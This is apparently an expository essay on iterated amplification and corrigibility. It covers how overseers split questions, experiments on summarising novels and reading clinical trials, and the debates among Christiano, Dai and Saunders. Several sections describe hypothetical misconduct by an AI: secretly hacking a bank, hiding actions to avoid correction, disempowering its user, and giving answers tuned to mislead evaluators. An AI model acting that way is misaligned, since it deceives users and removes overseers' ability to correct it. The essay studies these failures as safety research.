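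Dai later wrote that the reply lacked the detail and completeness he had hoped for, and that the field desperately needed explicit worked examples. He found it hard to attempt one himself because, if he got stuck, he wouldn't know whether he had made too little effort, lacked a skill, taken a wrong turn several branches earlier, or tried something impossible. His complaint is serious because the method depends on people following instructions, and without a complete example a new overseer can't check whether they have understood the instructions.

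Dai also asked how anyone would repair the instructions after a bad translation. Another participant suggested starting from the correct translation and asking, level by level, which replies would have to change. Dai objected that several different changes might fix the same answer, and that the trees of questions would be exponentially large. Training would also discard these trees.

### How much context each part needs

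Language models later made it possible to try splitting on ordinary text. Wu and colleagues, a team at OpenAI that included Christiano, trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise whole novels. A program split the text by a fixed rule. The model summarised a text directly if it was short enough. Otherwise, the program cut it into pieces, the model summarised each piece, and the program joined the summaries into a new text to summarise. The program cut an average book into about 200 passages of roughly 600 tokens each, where a token is a word or part of a word. A detail from the book usually had to survive four rounds of summarising to appear in the final summary.

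People wrote example summaries and chose between pairs of summaries from the model. Under their guidelines, a good summary covered what was important, was accurate and made sense without the original passage. Pronouns had to be clear to a reader who knew nothing else, and writers marked their own uncertainty in square brackets, such as "[maybe]". At higher levels, they described themes where possible instead of just listing events. If a passage contained only publishing details, they left the summary empty. An overseer's manual would also need rules for standalone wording, uncertainty and cases with nothing to report.

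A passage from the middle of a novel often makes little sense alone, so the system supplied as many earlier summaries from the same level of the tree as the model could take in. This helped, but the summaries didn't always contain the right fact. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks a character for their hand. The rest of the chapter makes it clear that the request is for a dance, but the model saw only the passage and reported a proposal of marriage. Wu and colleagues expect similar trouble with mystery novels, where an early detail becomes important only later. They also describe a harder case, in which many small hints build up to love or resentment, but each is too minor to be included in a chapter summary.

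The people who judged the summaries worked under the same restriction. They compared each summary only with the text it summarized, even when that text was itself a set of summaries written by the model. The researchers would have liked people to consult the book when those summaries were confusing or contradictory, but decided against it because their models could take in only limited text and because it would have complicated the work. Asking people to read whole books before writing or judging summaries would have cost more than fifty times as much per training example.

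To test the result, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020, wrote their own summaries and rated the model's. The best model received 6 out of 7 for more than 5 per cent of its summaries and 5 out of 7 for more than 15 per cent. On average, its summaries were still significantly worse than those written by people. Ratings for whole books were lower than ratings for any of the separate steps, as one would expect if errors build up. Just moving the points where the program cut the text changed the summaries significantly.

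The project gives good evidence that people can train a model on parts of a job without seeing the whole. The program always chose how to split the job, so the project gives no evidence about whether people can choose good splits. The researchers also never trained a single model to go straight from a book to its summary, so they tested only part of iterated amplification.

The dance example also conflicts with the security argument for small inputs. Under that argument, subquestions should reveal little about the larger question, but here the model needed to know the larger situation. Instruction writers can't fully do both, because each extra sentence of background makes some answers more accurate but also gives harmful text another way to reach the overseer.

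### Revising a split after it fails

The book team kept one splitting rule throughout, whereas Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023) revised theirs as they went in *Iterated Decomposition*. They worked at Ought, an organisation that also tested question-splitting with human participants, and were improving Elicit, its AI research assistant for scientific papers. They started with the simplest split that might work and ran it on papers for which people had already written correct answers. They then traced each wrong answer to the step that caused it, revised that step and ran the system again.

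One task was to decide whether a clinical trial used a placebo and, if so, to describe it. Elicit originally answered from the one paragraph of the paper that it ranked as most relevant. It classified 71 per cent of 48 trials correctly. The other 14 had all used a placebo, and each time the search had missed the clearest passage about it.

The researchers split the question in a new way, based on how they read such papers themselves. One branch identified and described the groups in the trial, and checked whether any of them received a placebo and whether participants could tell which group they were in. Another branch checked paragraph by paragraph whether there was a placebo, then combined the answers. Accuracy rose to 98 per cent, but when the researchers inspected the individual steps, they found that almost all the improvement came from the paragraph-by-paragraph check. Whenever the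 branch about groups found a likely placebo, it also found that participants might have been able to tell which group they were in, so it concluded that the matter was unclear.

A simple keyword search did nearly as well, with 94 per cent. But it described the placebo correctly only 10 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for the original system and 65 per cent for the revised one. The last two figures represent 5 and 13 correct descriptions in only 20 trials. An overseer's manual could easily contain steps like the branch about groups, which look sensible because experts reason that way but contribute nothing, and only testing each step would reveal them.

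The failure reports were misleading too. Elicit's instructions told the model to reply that the answer was not mentioned in the excerpt if it couldn't find one. In another task, the system had to report adherence, meaning how well the participants in each group had kept to their treatment. False reports that the paper didn't mention adherence made up 80 per cent of the original system's errors. In all 51 of these cases, the search had supplied the wrong paragraph, and the model correctly replied that this paragraph didn't mention adherence. In a tree of overseers, someone higher up could easily mistake "not mentioned in the excerpt" for "not mentioned anywhere in the paper". A report of failure therefore has to include what the assistant searched.

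Reppert and colleagues then used the failure reply to improve the search. They measured how likely the model was to produce the words of that reply after reading each paragraph. If p₁, p₂, …, pₜ are the probabilities of the reply's t tokens, each given the text before it, the score is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ)^(1/t)

A low score means that the model assigns a low probability to "not mentioned", so the paragraph probably contains an answer. For adherence, the system found 76 per cent of the relevant paragraphs, up from 9 per cent. Some of that gain came from selecting several paragraphs where the old system had selected one.

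They also tried two ways of helping the model once it had the right passages. One was to add missing background to each passage in square brackets, so that it would make sense alone. The other was to show the model worked examples, each with a question, a text, the relevant excerpts and an expert's answer. The percentages of correct answers were:

| System | Naming the trials | Naming the groups | Adherence |
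|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 40 | 55 | 53 |
| Improved search | 55 | 78 | 61 |
| Improved search and added background | 65 | 75 | 54 |
| Improved search and worked examples | 70 | 86 | 70 |

Reppert and colleagues compare the added background with the original system, and it seems to help with naming both the groups and the trials. Compared with the improved search alone, it helped only with naming the trials and made adherence answers worse. The researchers found that most passages about adherence already made sense on their own, so the background added noise. A rule to include as much context as possible could add noise for human overseers too.

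Worked examples helped on all three tasks. With them, the model's answer included an average daily intake of about 400 kilocalories, where it might otherwise have included only that both groups had good compliance. The examples showed how much detail an expert would include, which a general request for a complete answer had not made clear. This gives some support to Dai's request, although a worked answer to one small question is much easier to write than a worked path through a whole tree.

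Correct answers to the subquestions don't guarantee a correct answer to the main question. Reppert and colleagues cite 2022 work by Press and colleagues on questions that need several facts. Even when language models answered every subquestion correctly, they got the main question wrong about 40 per cent of the time. Asking the models to write out their reasoning narrowed this gap, and having them ask and answer follow-up questions narrowed it further.

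The method requires correct answers to compare with, but iterated amplification is meant for questions where nobody has them. A team could still revise its instructions using questions it can check, though it would have to assume that the same splits work on questions it can't check.

### When models write the subquestions

Reppert and colleagues expected language models to take over writing and repairing splits, and by 2025 models were doing much of the splitting in commercial products. In Anthropic's multi-agent research system, which the company described in June 2025, a lead model plans an investigation and sends parts of it to subagents, other models that search in parallel.

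Anthropic's engineers found that short instructions didn't work. When the lead model asked for research on the semiconductor shortage, one subagent looked into the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. The engineers concluded that each subagent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear task boundaries. They also gave the lead model rules about effort, because early versions started dozens of subagents for simple questions. These requirements closely match the list for human overseers, and the effort rules serve the same purpose as the budgets in meta-execution.

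Cemri and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, sorted failures from several such systems into fourteen kinds and placed about two-fifths of the failures under specification and system design. Better instructions would not prevent all of these, because the category also includes agents that ignored a clear task description, repeated steps they had finished, or lost track of the earlier conversation.

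The lesson about wording applies to people too, because an assistant who sees only a message can't know what its writer left out. Clear boundaries would also stop two human assistants from doing the same work. The success of these products is weaker evidence about whether iterated amplification would be safe. In Anthropic's system, the lead model divides the work without a person demonstrating or approving each split, whereas amplification relies on the overseer's own way of splitting questions to convey what counts as a good answer. The subagents are also capable before they receive any instructions, unlike the first assistants in amplification.

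### One manual or many

Chi Nguyen, who summarized Christiano's research agenda in 2019, worries that every way of splitting a question might suit only a narrow kind of task. A team would then need an unmanageable number of manuals. Nguyen thinks task-specific manuals would probably work for only a limited number of tasks that are broad enough to be useful.

The systems built so far give this worry some support. The five puzzles of 2018 needed five different rules, the rule for novels works only for summarising, and the split for placebos is no use for any other question. But Reppert and colleagues also applied the method that worked best on clinical trials, the improved search with worked examples, to 100 questions about papers on language processing. Accuracy rose from 38 per cent with the original system to 69 per cent. They had to supply new examples but didn't have to design a new split.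 The test changed the subject but not the kind of work, which was still finding answers in scientific papers.

Christiano is more optimistic. He suggests a game in which one person names a task that seems hard to split and another proposes a split. The split usually adds new kinds of subquestion for the system to handle, but in his experience it is very hard to get stuck. However, the game only tests whether someone can think of a split. As Dai's unfinished example shows, they can do that and still be far from having instructions that a stranger could follow.

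If some tasks are much easier to split than others, the system's abilities will develop unevenly. Nguyen, drawing on an argument by Dai, gives the example of a system that can split up the task of designing more destructive nuclear weapons but not the task of finding ways to keep the peace. A team that writes manuals for the easiest tasks first could unintentionally cause this imbalance.

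## Instructions that keep the user in control

An overseer can split a question sensibly at every step and still produce a system that works against its user. In Christiano's example from *Universality and security amplification*, an overseer has to decide what the system should do for a user. The overseer asks one assistant "What does the user want?" and receives a description of the user's values, then asks another "What behavior is best according to those values?" and acts on the reply. Christiano thinks the overseer has accidentally produced incorrigible behaviour, even though both questions sound helpful and both assistants answer in good faith.

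### Why the second question is dangerous

The second question relies on the description of the user's values being correct, but that description is a guess. In an invented example, the system has a plan that is worth 10 to the user if they don't mind how it works and does 100 worth of damage if they do. Asking first takes time worth 1, and the system drops the plan if the user objects.

| What the system assumes | Value of acting at once | Value of asking first |
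|---|---|---|
| The user doesn't mind | 10 | 9 |
| 80% likely that the user doesn't mind | −12 | 7 |
| 99.5% likely that the user doesn't mind | 9.45 | 8.95 |

If the description records only the most likely case, as in the top row, asking wastes time, and a search for the best behaviour will never select it. Once the system accounts for a 20 per cent doubt, asking is clearly better.

Christiano would have the overseer ask instead, "Given my best guess about the user's values, what should I do?" Whoever answers this knows that the values are a guess, so the best action may be to find out more. Christiano points out that, besides its uncertainty, the system must also represent that the values are supposed to be the user's. Otherwise, it has no reason to treat the user's objections as evidence that the guess is wrong.

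The bottom row of the table shows why asking about uncertainty doesn't fully protect the user. Above 99 per cent confidence, acting without asking scores higher, but the system's confidence may be mistaken. Christiano therefore wants overseers to check the steps of a plan as well. An overseer working backwards from a goal might decide to make sure that "this meddlesome human" can't stop the system, and should notice that this step is bad and reject it. That check works even if the estimate of the user's values is wrong.

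In *Corrigibility*, Christiano argues that if a system accepts correction only because this serves the long-term values it shares with its overseer, a slight difference in those values turns the two into adversaries. The system then has a reason to prevent correction, because it predicts that correction will lead to a worse result by its own values.

Byrnes offers a human parallel for rejecting a plan while still thinking about it. Alex admires Hugh, who values honesty. Tricking Hugh into thinking Alex is honest would win Hugh's approval later, but as soon as Alex considers the trick, he imagines Hugh disapproving. Byrnes takes this as evidence that such a check is compatible with general intelligence, though he doesn't know whether it offers a route to safe AI.

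Overseers must take the same care with small subquestions. Christiano says that an overseer should never ask for the fastest way to make the user some toast. They should ask for the fastest way to do it corrigibly, or ask for a method along with its advantages and disadvantages.

Christiano expects this care to require a larger tree for the same performance, but hopes the trained model will need few extra resources. Dai suspects it will be a greater disadvantage in competition. In a later discussion, Christiano argued that a user's AI could copy whatever strategy worked well for its rivals. Dai replied with the example of a chess player facing a superhuman AI. The player may see that the opponent keeps getting better positions, but have no way to do the same except by handing every decision to an AI that aims directly at winning. A player who kept their own judgement in the process would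 then lose the game.

### Two careful readers misread the example

Christiano explained much of this only after Saunders and Dai had misunderstood him, in the discussion of Dai's *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018).

Saunders thought the split was unsafe only if the assistant answering the second question had a better model of the user than the assistant answering the first. The system might then pursue a slightly wrong version of the user's values while understanding the user well enough to foresee that they would correct it if they found out. He suggested it would be acceptable to split the questions if both assistants had the same model, or if the system searched only mildly for the best behaviour. Christiano disagreed. He thought the second question would never be robustly corrigible, even with a very good model of the user and very mild optimisation.

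Dai had assumed that the description of the user's values would include uncertainty, because leaving it out seemed too obvious a mistake. He thought Christiano was saying that the overseer had to give more priority to keeping the user in control. After learning what Christiano meant, he guessed that more than 80 per cent of readers had also been confused.

Christiano agreed that the passage was confusing and that he had been sloppy. He added that the two questions are a good way to predict which action the user would judge best. They become unsafe when the overseer uses them to decide what to do. An instruction that banned the questions would therefore also ban a legitimate use.

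He also said that he didn't know exactly what the overseer should do to be corrigible, and that his replacement question had probably been misunderstood too. His original account also admits that being sensible isn't enough, because the overseer needs to know what kinds of optimisation make a system incorrigible. Christiano thinks a sufficiently paranoid person might already manage this, but he expects it to go well mainly because he expects researchers to make progress on the theory.

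Saunders and Dai knew the proposal well and could question its inventor. A newly hired overseer who received the same two sentences would be less likely to understand them, so a manual would need to explain the reason for the rule and give several examples of its use.

### Knowledge behind a helpful answer

Answering Christiano's replacement question still requires a good guess about the user. Dai argues that overseers who work from narrow instructions won't be able to make one, for the same reason that people who see only a few words can't translate well.

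Dai tried to describe what he does when he is being corrigible. He builds a model of the user from everything he knows about them and about people in general, and uses it to work out what the request means. Then he looks for a course of action that balances the request against the user's morals and values, and above all keeps the user in control. This takes background knowledge, a procedure for modelling someone, and judgement about how to weigh competing considerations. Dai says that people can't find most of this by introspection, so they can't write it into a manual.

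Ambiguity makes the problem worse because a reader needs to understand a language well to notice that a sentence has two meanings. So an instruction to ask about ambiguous requests helps only overseers who notice the ambiguity. Dai expects narrowly instructed overseers to take requests too literally without realising they have misunderstood.

A larger system might learn about people from books, recordings or human advisers. Dai sees two problems. If overseers do little more than carry out literal instructions, ordinary machine learning might learn the same things without them. Human advisers face the same dilemma as overseers, because they either read material that may corrupt them or see too little to use what they know. Dai concludes that corrigibility can't be learned safely, or at least that he doesn't see how.

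*The limits of corrigibility*, a 2018 critique of Christiano's approach, supports Dai on one point. It claims that outside a few simple cases, strong corrigibility requires working out human values, and that this matters more as an AI's decisions become more powerful and longer-term.

Christiano thinks a rough understanding of somebody's preferences is enough to prevent the worst behaviour. A system doesn't need an accurate model of those preferences to predict that the person doesn't want it to lie to them, or that they want it to turn off when they press the off button. His *Act based agents* similarly argues that even the vaguest understanding of people is enough to rule out killing the user. He also argues that judging whether a plan would mislead someone is easier than devising a deceptive plan, so a system that can devise one should be able to recognise that it is deceptive. He expects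 predictions of what an overseer would want to improve as systems become more capable.

These arguments cover actions that almost any user would reject. Dai's concern also includes requests whose right answer depends on the particular user. If the city in the transit example asks for the cheapest way to finish a line by 2030, one possible plan leaves out the lifts at three stations. This plan doesn't involve lying to the city or disabling an off button, so an assistant would need to know something about the city to realise that it should ask first.

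### Two diagnoses of a bank hack

Dai gave Saunders and Christiano a test case. A user asks an AI to make some money, and it hacks into a bank without leaving a trace, because it doesn't know that this is against the user's morals.

Saunders distinguishes two meanings of corrigibility. A system has "intent corrigibility" if it never deliberately tries to bring about a bad outcome, and "consequence corrigibility" if its actions lead to results that people would describe as corrigible. He thinks iterated amplification needs to guarantee good intent even in the worst case, but can guarantee only good average performance on consequences, because no system with limited reasoning can foresee everything.

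Saunders classified the hack as a failure of intent. The AI had a rough model of the user's morals and optimised it too hard, so it found an action that scored well on the model but badly by the user's real standards. To avoid this, the AI needs to know that optimising an approximate goal can go wrong, but it doesn't need detailed knowledge of the user. It could have asked the user about their morals or looked for a plan closer to what they probably had in mind. Saunders contrasted this with a user who doesn't mind the hack as long as it doesn't land them in jail. If the AI underestimates the police and that user goes to jail, the failure is one of consequences.

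Christiano called the original bank hack a failure of competence and thinks a competent system would easily avoid it. In his view, the AI would be incorrigible only if it hid the hack because it knew the user would correct it on seeing the hack, or if it cut back its usual ways of informing people and asking for feedback. Working against the user in these ways takes a deliberate act, so he thinks training can more plausibly prevent it than prevent every misunderstanding.

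On Saunders's view, the instructions have to guarantee good intent, so they must prevent every case like the bank. Christiano's view allows an occasional moral misjudgement, as long as the instructions prevent every attempt to escape correction. A team that sees only the system's actions may not be able to tell which failure has occurred, since the same untraceable transfer could come from ignorance or from a wish to avoid correction.

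Christiano's tolerance depends on users being able to correct mistakes later. He said that hacking a bank is not nearly severe enough to take a system out of the basin in which correction gradually improves it. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, a critique from 2025, describes the basin as an abstract picture of how engineers test a design, find a problem, work out its cause and design a fix. On that description, an untraceable hack is a bad example of a recoverable mistake, because the engineers can't start correcting it until somebody finds out about it.

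### What Dai had misunderstood

Later in the discussion, Dai wrote that he had seriously misunderstood what Christiano meant by corrigible. He had relied on Christiano's published list, which includes helping users clarify their preferences and remain in control of their resources. Dai thought both required a system to model the user and detect ambiguity nearly as well as a person.

Christiano said he had meant helping with these things to the best of the system's ability. His definition sets no minimum level of skill, so a clumsy assistant can be corrigible. He called Dai's post a reasonable response to his public writing, and a reasonable but not decisive objection to his best guess about how amplification could work. He still had no simple definition to offer. Dai added a note to the top of the post warning that he had used the word differently.

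Christiano hoped instead for a small set of reasoning steps that would introduce no incorrigible optimisation as the tree grew, and that would become more competent at modelling users and noticing ambiguity. He agreed with Dai that such a set couldn't reliably detect ambiguities at the start. Saunders was more hopeful that AI researchers could train an overseer to find them, though Dai doubted that this training would differ from writing the program by hand.

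The clarification settles what the word means but doesn't resolve much of Dai's practical concern. He argued that an AI that is much worse than a person at modelling users will either refuse most requests or make many more mistakes than a human assistant. Christiano didn't think such an AI would necessarily be more dangerous, because modelling the user is only one of the things that make an assistant safe. He also doubted that an AI of roughly human ability would be worse at modelling users, since he expected the model's capacity to matter more than how its training began. Neither had an experiment to support his view.

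They also disagreed about how large a mistake Christiano's definition of alignment can cover. Dai argued that some mistakes about values must be so severe that an AI making them no longer counts as trying to do what the user wants, but said he didn't know where to draw the line. Christiano had no formal definition that could be used to draw it.

An aligned system can still take control away from its user. Christiano gives the example of an AI that effectively pursues his long-term values. It would probably disempower him in the short term so that it could expand faster and keep him safer. He calls this system aligned but not corrigible, so a manual that only told overseers to serve the user's interests would permit such a system.

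### Whose control

A system's trainer and its user are usually different people. *Corrigibility* mostly discusses one human, the overseer, and Dai asked Christiano whether the system should obey the trainer or the user.

Christiano said that he usually imagines the overseer and end user as being like a Google engineer and a visitor to Google's website. The overseer trains a question-answering system that is corrigible to whoever asks the questions, then asks it what an agent should do to be corrigible to its customer, Alice. The agent is helpful to Alice only because the overseer asked for that. Christiano accepts that the agent will be imperfectly corrigible to her if the engineers' motives are imperfect, as with other technologies.

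Dai pointed out that company policy would also limit what Alice can ask for. The system would refuse to give her its source code or help her hack a bank. The company also wouldn't let her modify the system or shut it down, although researchers first used "corrigible" for systems that let their operators do that. He wondered whether it would be clearer to call the agent helpful as far as company policy allows.

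A manual therefore has to specify who controls what. In the transit example, the city might decide what the system recommends and which plans go ahead, while the company that runs the system keeps the power to inspect it, correct it and turn it off. An overseer who is told only to "keep the user in control" might obey a city official who asks the system to hide its activity from the company.

### A sample instruction

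The following six rules are an invented illustration of what a manual might tell overseers who plan actions for a user:

1. Ask what the system should do for this user now, given your best guess about what they want. Don't ask what would best satisfy the guess.
2. Write down your guess and what would change it.
3. For each step of a plan, ask who could notice it, stop it or reverse it. Reject any step that takes this ability away from the user or from the people responsible for the system, however useful the step is.
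4. Ask the user before any step that is hard to reverse, uses other people's property, or might be something they would object to. Describe it plainly enough for them to see why they might object.
5. Tell the user what the system did, including anything that went wrong.
6. Copy rules 3 and 4 into every subquestion that asks for a plan.

Suppose an overseer receives Dai's request to make some money and asks an assistant for possible methods, the objections to each, and who could notice or stop it. The reply lists selling unused furniture, taking weekend work and hacking a bank without leaving a trace. Rule 3 excludes the hack because the user couldn't notice it in time to stop it. The overseer can reject it without knowing the user's morals, or whether the assistant suggested secrecy out of ignorance or to avoid correction.

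Rule 3 would allow a hack that the user could watch and interrupt. Rule 4 would make the overseer ask first, but it mentions other people's property only because its writer already knew about the bank. If the user then approved the theft, keeping the user in control would give the overseer no reason to refuse. Protecting the bank requires a separate rule, such as the company policy in Dai's example.

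The wording of the assistant's reply matters too. If it proposes to "consolidate inactive balances", an overseer may not realise that the balances belong to strangers, and the same phrase could mislead the user when the overseer asks for permission. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) describes corrigibility as following a human overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing them, and a misleading request for permission would be inappropriate influence.

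Rule 2 follows a format that Christiano suggested for recording values. An overseer might write that the user mostly cares about one thing in a certain kind of situation, but that this could change if the system could influence something else. Dai asked how overseers who improvise such notes without a theory could know when the notes are unreliable. Christiano agreed that recognising one's own mistakes may be hard, but saw no reason to expect a simple, systematic error such as overconfidence.

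Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* gives a system five goals in a similar order of priority: deference, preserving access to the off switch, truthfulness, low impact, and the task itself. It weights them so that no gain on a lower goal can make up for a loss on a higher one. Under Rule 3, likewise, no profit can justify a step that prevents people from intervening. Nayebi's proofs are about the off-switch game, a mathematical model of a machine that a person may want to turn off. An overseer with a request in plain English still has to judge which steps reduce the user's control.

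Some mistakes will pass all six rules. The system might buy shares in a weapons company for a user who turns out to be a pacifist. The overseer would have had no reason to expect an objection, but the user would read about the purchase in the report, and the system would sell the shares. This mistake fits Christiano's idea of a recoverable error much better than the bank hack does.

Rule 4 is harder to rely on for serious decisions, because the overseer has to recognise them. zhukeepa, a commenter on Dai's post, argued that corrigibility depends on this skill and proposed a test for it. Whenever the person a system works for would recognise an action as high-impact, the system must also do so with probability at least 1 − ε, for some small ε. To pass, the system might need to see the world as that person does. A programmer whose assistant sees things differently can usually restore an earlier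 version of the code, but a founder who hands a company to a chief executive with the wrong instincts may lose it.

Christiano argued that a system can be corrigible without recognising every important decision. A system that overlooks the moral importance of an action may do great harm, but he doesn't count this as working against the user. The error rate still matters to the user. If ε is 0.01, a system that considers a thousand high-impact actions could fail to recognise about ten of them, and rule 4 wouldn't prompt the overseer to ask about those ten.

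## Forbidding dangerous searches and computations

Rules about plans cover which proposals an overseer should reject, but not how the overseer should look for proposals. An overseer might run a program that finds one, or have assistants write a thousand and keep the one that sounds best. Hubinger's main argument for the safety of imitative amplification assumes that instructions can forbid running such a program. Saunders thinks they must also forbid picking the best-sounding proposal from a large number.

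### Aligned at the optimum

Hubinger made the argument in 2020. Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a number that measures how far the model's outputs fall short of the training objective. He calls a loss function L "outer aligned at optimum" if every model M that reaches the lowest possible loss, L(M) = l*, is at least trying to do what people want.

No real model will reach l*, but Hubinger cares about the optimum because of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking a goal once somebody optimises hard for the measure. A loss function may work well for today's models and fail for stronger ones. That failure is less likely if even a model with a perfect score would behave acceptably, though Hubinger accepts that a model could still go wrong before it reaches that score.

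In imitative amplification, the model with the lowest loss is HCH. Researchers can reason about HCH because it consists of people, and they can tell those people what to do. Hubinger thinks that if the instructions rule out things like running arbitrary programs, there is a strong case that HCH as a whole is aligned.

He sees no comparable argument for approval-based amplification, because nobody knows what its optimum looks like. Each round trains a model to win approval, so the people in the tree consult models whose answers are optimized to impress them. One possible fix is for overseers to write their own answer first and then rate how close the model's answer is to it. Hubinger doubts this would work, because overseers would still read the model's answer before rating it.

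Readers also questioned the argument for imitation. One pointed out that if a loss function checks only answers, it can't distinguish a good model from one that hacks its computer and then gives the same answers. Hubinger replied that the model's outputs should include every channel through which the model can affect anything. This fixes the definition, but a real training process would have to monitor all those channels. Another reader observed that human society is also just a group of humans, and it often does things that no single intelligent person would choose to do.

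### Why an arbitrary program is dangerous

Hubinger calls an arbitrary program an "arbitrary Turing machine". A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer, with a tape of symbols, a current state and a table of rules. At each step, it reads one symbol, and the table gives the symbol to write in its place, the next state and the direction to move. With a suitable table, it can run any program that an ordinary computer can.

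A chain of overseers can operate such a machine without knowing what it does. Suppose the tape reads 1011, the first overseer starts at the right-hand end, and each overseer has these instructions: "If you see a 1, change it to 0 and pass the tape to an assistant, who should look at the next symbol to the left. If you see a 0, change it to 1 and stop." The first two overseers each change a 1 to a 0, and the third changes a 0 to a 1 and stops, so the tape now reads 1100. They have added one to eleven in binary, although their instructions never mention numbers. With a longer table, the chain could run a program that writes blackmail letters, and each overseer's task would look just as innocent.

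Hubinger's *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020) uses the same arrangement to prove how powerful HCH could be. Each person receives the state and tape of a Turing machine, carries out one step and asks the model for the result of the remaining steps. If people can pass pointers, as in meta-execution, the tape can be any length. The tree can then answer any yes-or-no question that some program is guaranteed to settle eventually.

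If people can pass only ordinary text, the Turing machine's tape has to be short enough for one person to copy. Hubinger's follow-up, *Weak HCH accesses EXP* (2020), avoids copying the tape by having overseers ask which symbol was at position j after step i, and work out the answer from questions about step i − 1. Writing the step number 10³⁰ takes only 31 digits, so short messages can describe a very long computation.

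These proofs depend on what the ban forbids, so they give no reason to think HCH would be strong under the ban. They don't show that it would be weak either, because people might find other ways to solve hard problems. The proofs also assume a perfectly trained model and a person who can solve any problem solvable in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. A commenter on *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* noted that multiplying a trillion numbers meets this definition, yet no person could do it.

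Yudkowsky (2018) explains in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* that if good people operate the parts of a Turing machine and none of them understands the whole, their goodness doesn't pass to the machine. Letting them depart from the rules when something seems wrong doesn't help, because they can't tell when something is wrong. His example is Hessian-free optimization, a calculus-based method for training neural networks. An overseer who works for one day, and has only just learned algebra by the end of it, can't judge whether the tree of overseers is using the method for good or harm.

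In his replies to Yudkowsky, Christiano agrees that aligned overseers can carry out unaligned optimisation, and that this would put them "back to square one". He thinks misalignment comes from particular optimisation pressures, so the task is to make the tree more capable without introducing those pressures. Yudkowsky doubts that people can do this for advanced work. Christiano proposes that the two of them find simple tasks on which their intuitions differ and run experiments.

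Overseers need some programs, such as a spreadsheet for comparing transit costs, so a ban on all of them would be too broad. The instructions might allow tools the team has checked and short programs the overseer can explain. They might forbid overseers to run code that arrived with a question or was produced by a search, or to divide a computation among assistants so that nobody knows its purpose.

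Overseers who see only fragments would find the last rule very hard to follow. People who pass each other material they haven't read can accidentally become a general-purpose computer, as noted in the prize-winning objection to small inputs. Dai adds that it isn't clear how low-bandwidth overseers could do complex tasks without running arbitrary programs. Hubinger's argument assumes overseers who can read more, so it offers little support for the version that Christiano designed to resist attacks.

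A flat ban might be unnecessary if the system of overseers is "ascription universal". Christiano uses this term in *Towards formalizing universality* for a question-answering system that is, roughly, better informed than any particular simpler computation. Overseers in such a system could run a program and know everything it had worked out, so they would have a chance of noticing if it was working against them. Christiano believes the alignment of iterated amplification largely depends on whether HCH has this property, which nobody has established.

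### Searching for approval

Saunders replied to Hubinger that, as well as banning arbitrary programs, the instructions must stop overseers from searching through arbitrary texts for the one that would earn the most approval. He thought specifying such restrictions could take significant further alignment work. Without them, he put imitative amplification in the same class as approval-based amplification.

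He had given his reasons the year before, posting as William_S (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework*. Let M₁ be the current model and M₂ an overseer assisted by many copies of M₁. Somebody asks question Y, and D is the set of possible answers, such as every text of fewer than 100 characters. Saunders compares two ways of improving M₁:

- **Imitation:** M₁ proposes an answer. The overseer draws another from D, asks M₂ how good it is, and keeps whichever answer scores higher. After many draws, training makes M₁ more likely to give the surviving answer.
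- **Reinforcement learning:** M₁ produces an answer X, and M₂ scores it. Training then adjusts M₁ by the score multiplied by ∇ log p(X), where p(X) is the probability that M₁ gives X and ∇ log p(X) is the adjustment that raises log p(X) fastest. An answer that scores 0.9 therefore has nine times the influence of an equally likely answer that scores 0.1.

With unlimited computation and perfect distillation, both methods lead to the answer in D that M₂ rates highest.

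Dai objected that a model trained by imitation should copy whatever the overseer does, so if the overseer limits a search out of caution, the model should learn to do the same. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, thought that both of Saunders's methods were really reinforcement learning, since the first combines a random search with training on the winner. Shah took imitation to mean collecting M₂'s own answers to many questions and training the model on them.

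Saunders answered that he meant an overseer who is allowed to do anything, including searching through every possible answer. Imitation allows this by default. Researchers could tell overseers to search less, but they would have to work out what kind of limited search is safe and still keep the system capable.

His claim holds for overseers without restrictions, and Dai's objection shows why restrictions matter. A model trained by imitation learns to search for approval only if its overseers do, and instructions can forbid this. In approval-based training, the training algorithm does the searching, so instructions to overseers can't prevent it.

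An overseer can also start a search without noticing. In one of Saunders's examples, an overseer judges an action by a system that plays a video game by asking, "What is the most useful information to provide about the consequences of action A?" The system could learn to answer by maximising how useful the overseer finds the information. In the transit example, asking for "the most convincing case for design B" can start the same kind of search. It is safer to ask, "What are the main advantages of design B, and what evidence is there for each?", though a model trained for approval could still choose the advantages that sound best.

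### How quickly a search finds a misleading answer

Suppose that 1 per cent of candidate answers are misleading, and that the overseer rates every misleading answer above every honest one. An overseer who picks the highest-rated of N candidates will then pick a misleading answer whenever the candidates include at least one. The probability of that is 1 − 0.99ᴺ, the same formula as for a failure somewhere in a tree of N overseers.

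Searching also finds better honest answers. If honest answers range evenly in quality from 0 to 1, the best of N has an average quality of N/(N + 1).

| Candidates compared | Chance of picking a misleading answer | Average quality of the best answer if all are honest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.91 |
| 100 | 63% | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 0.999 |

Increasing the number of candidates from 10 to 100 improves an honest answer only slightly, but it makes a misleading answer the likely result. The best number of candidates is six if a misleading answer does as much harm as a perfect answer does good, and two if it does ten times as much harm.

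The figures are invented, but experiments have caught trained models misleading their evaluators. A better judge would allow a longer search. If only one candidate in 10,000 could fool the overseer, the chance of a misleading pick would reach 63 per cent at 10,000 candidates instead of 100. But if a thousand overseers each compare ten candidates, they also examine 10,000 in total, and the chance that at least one overseer picks a misleading answer is the same 63 per cent. The tree therefore needs a limit as well as each overseer.

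Dai raised this problem for long training runs. If M₂ has a weakness, training will eventually try an answer that exploits it, and then make that answer more common. Saunders agreed and thought that imitation has the same problem. He hoped that M₂ could examine each new candidate more thoroughly than the one before. For example, if the chance that the i-th candidate is misleading and gets through is 0.01/i², the total chance stays below 1.7 per cent however long the search lasts. This works only if enough effort will expose any misleading answer. He also hoped that M₂ could be strict enough to reject bad answers, even if it also rejected many good ones. He called both hopes IOUs.

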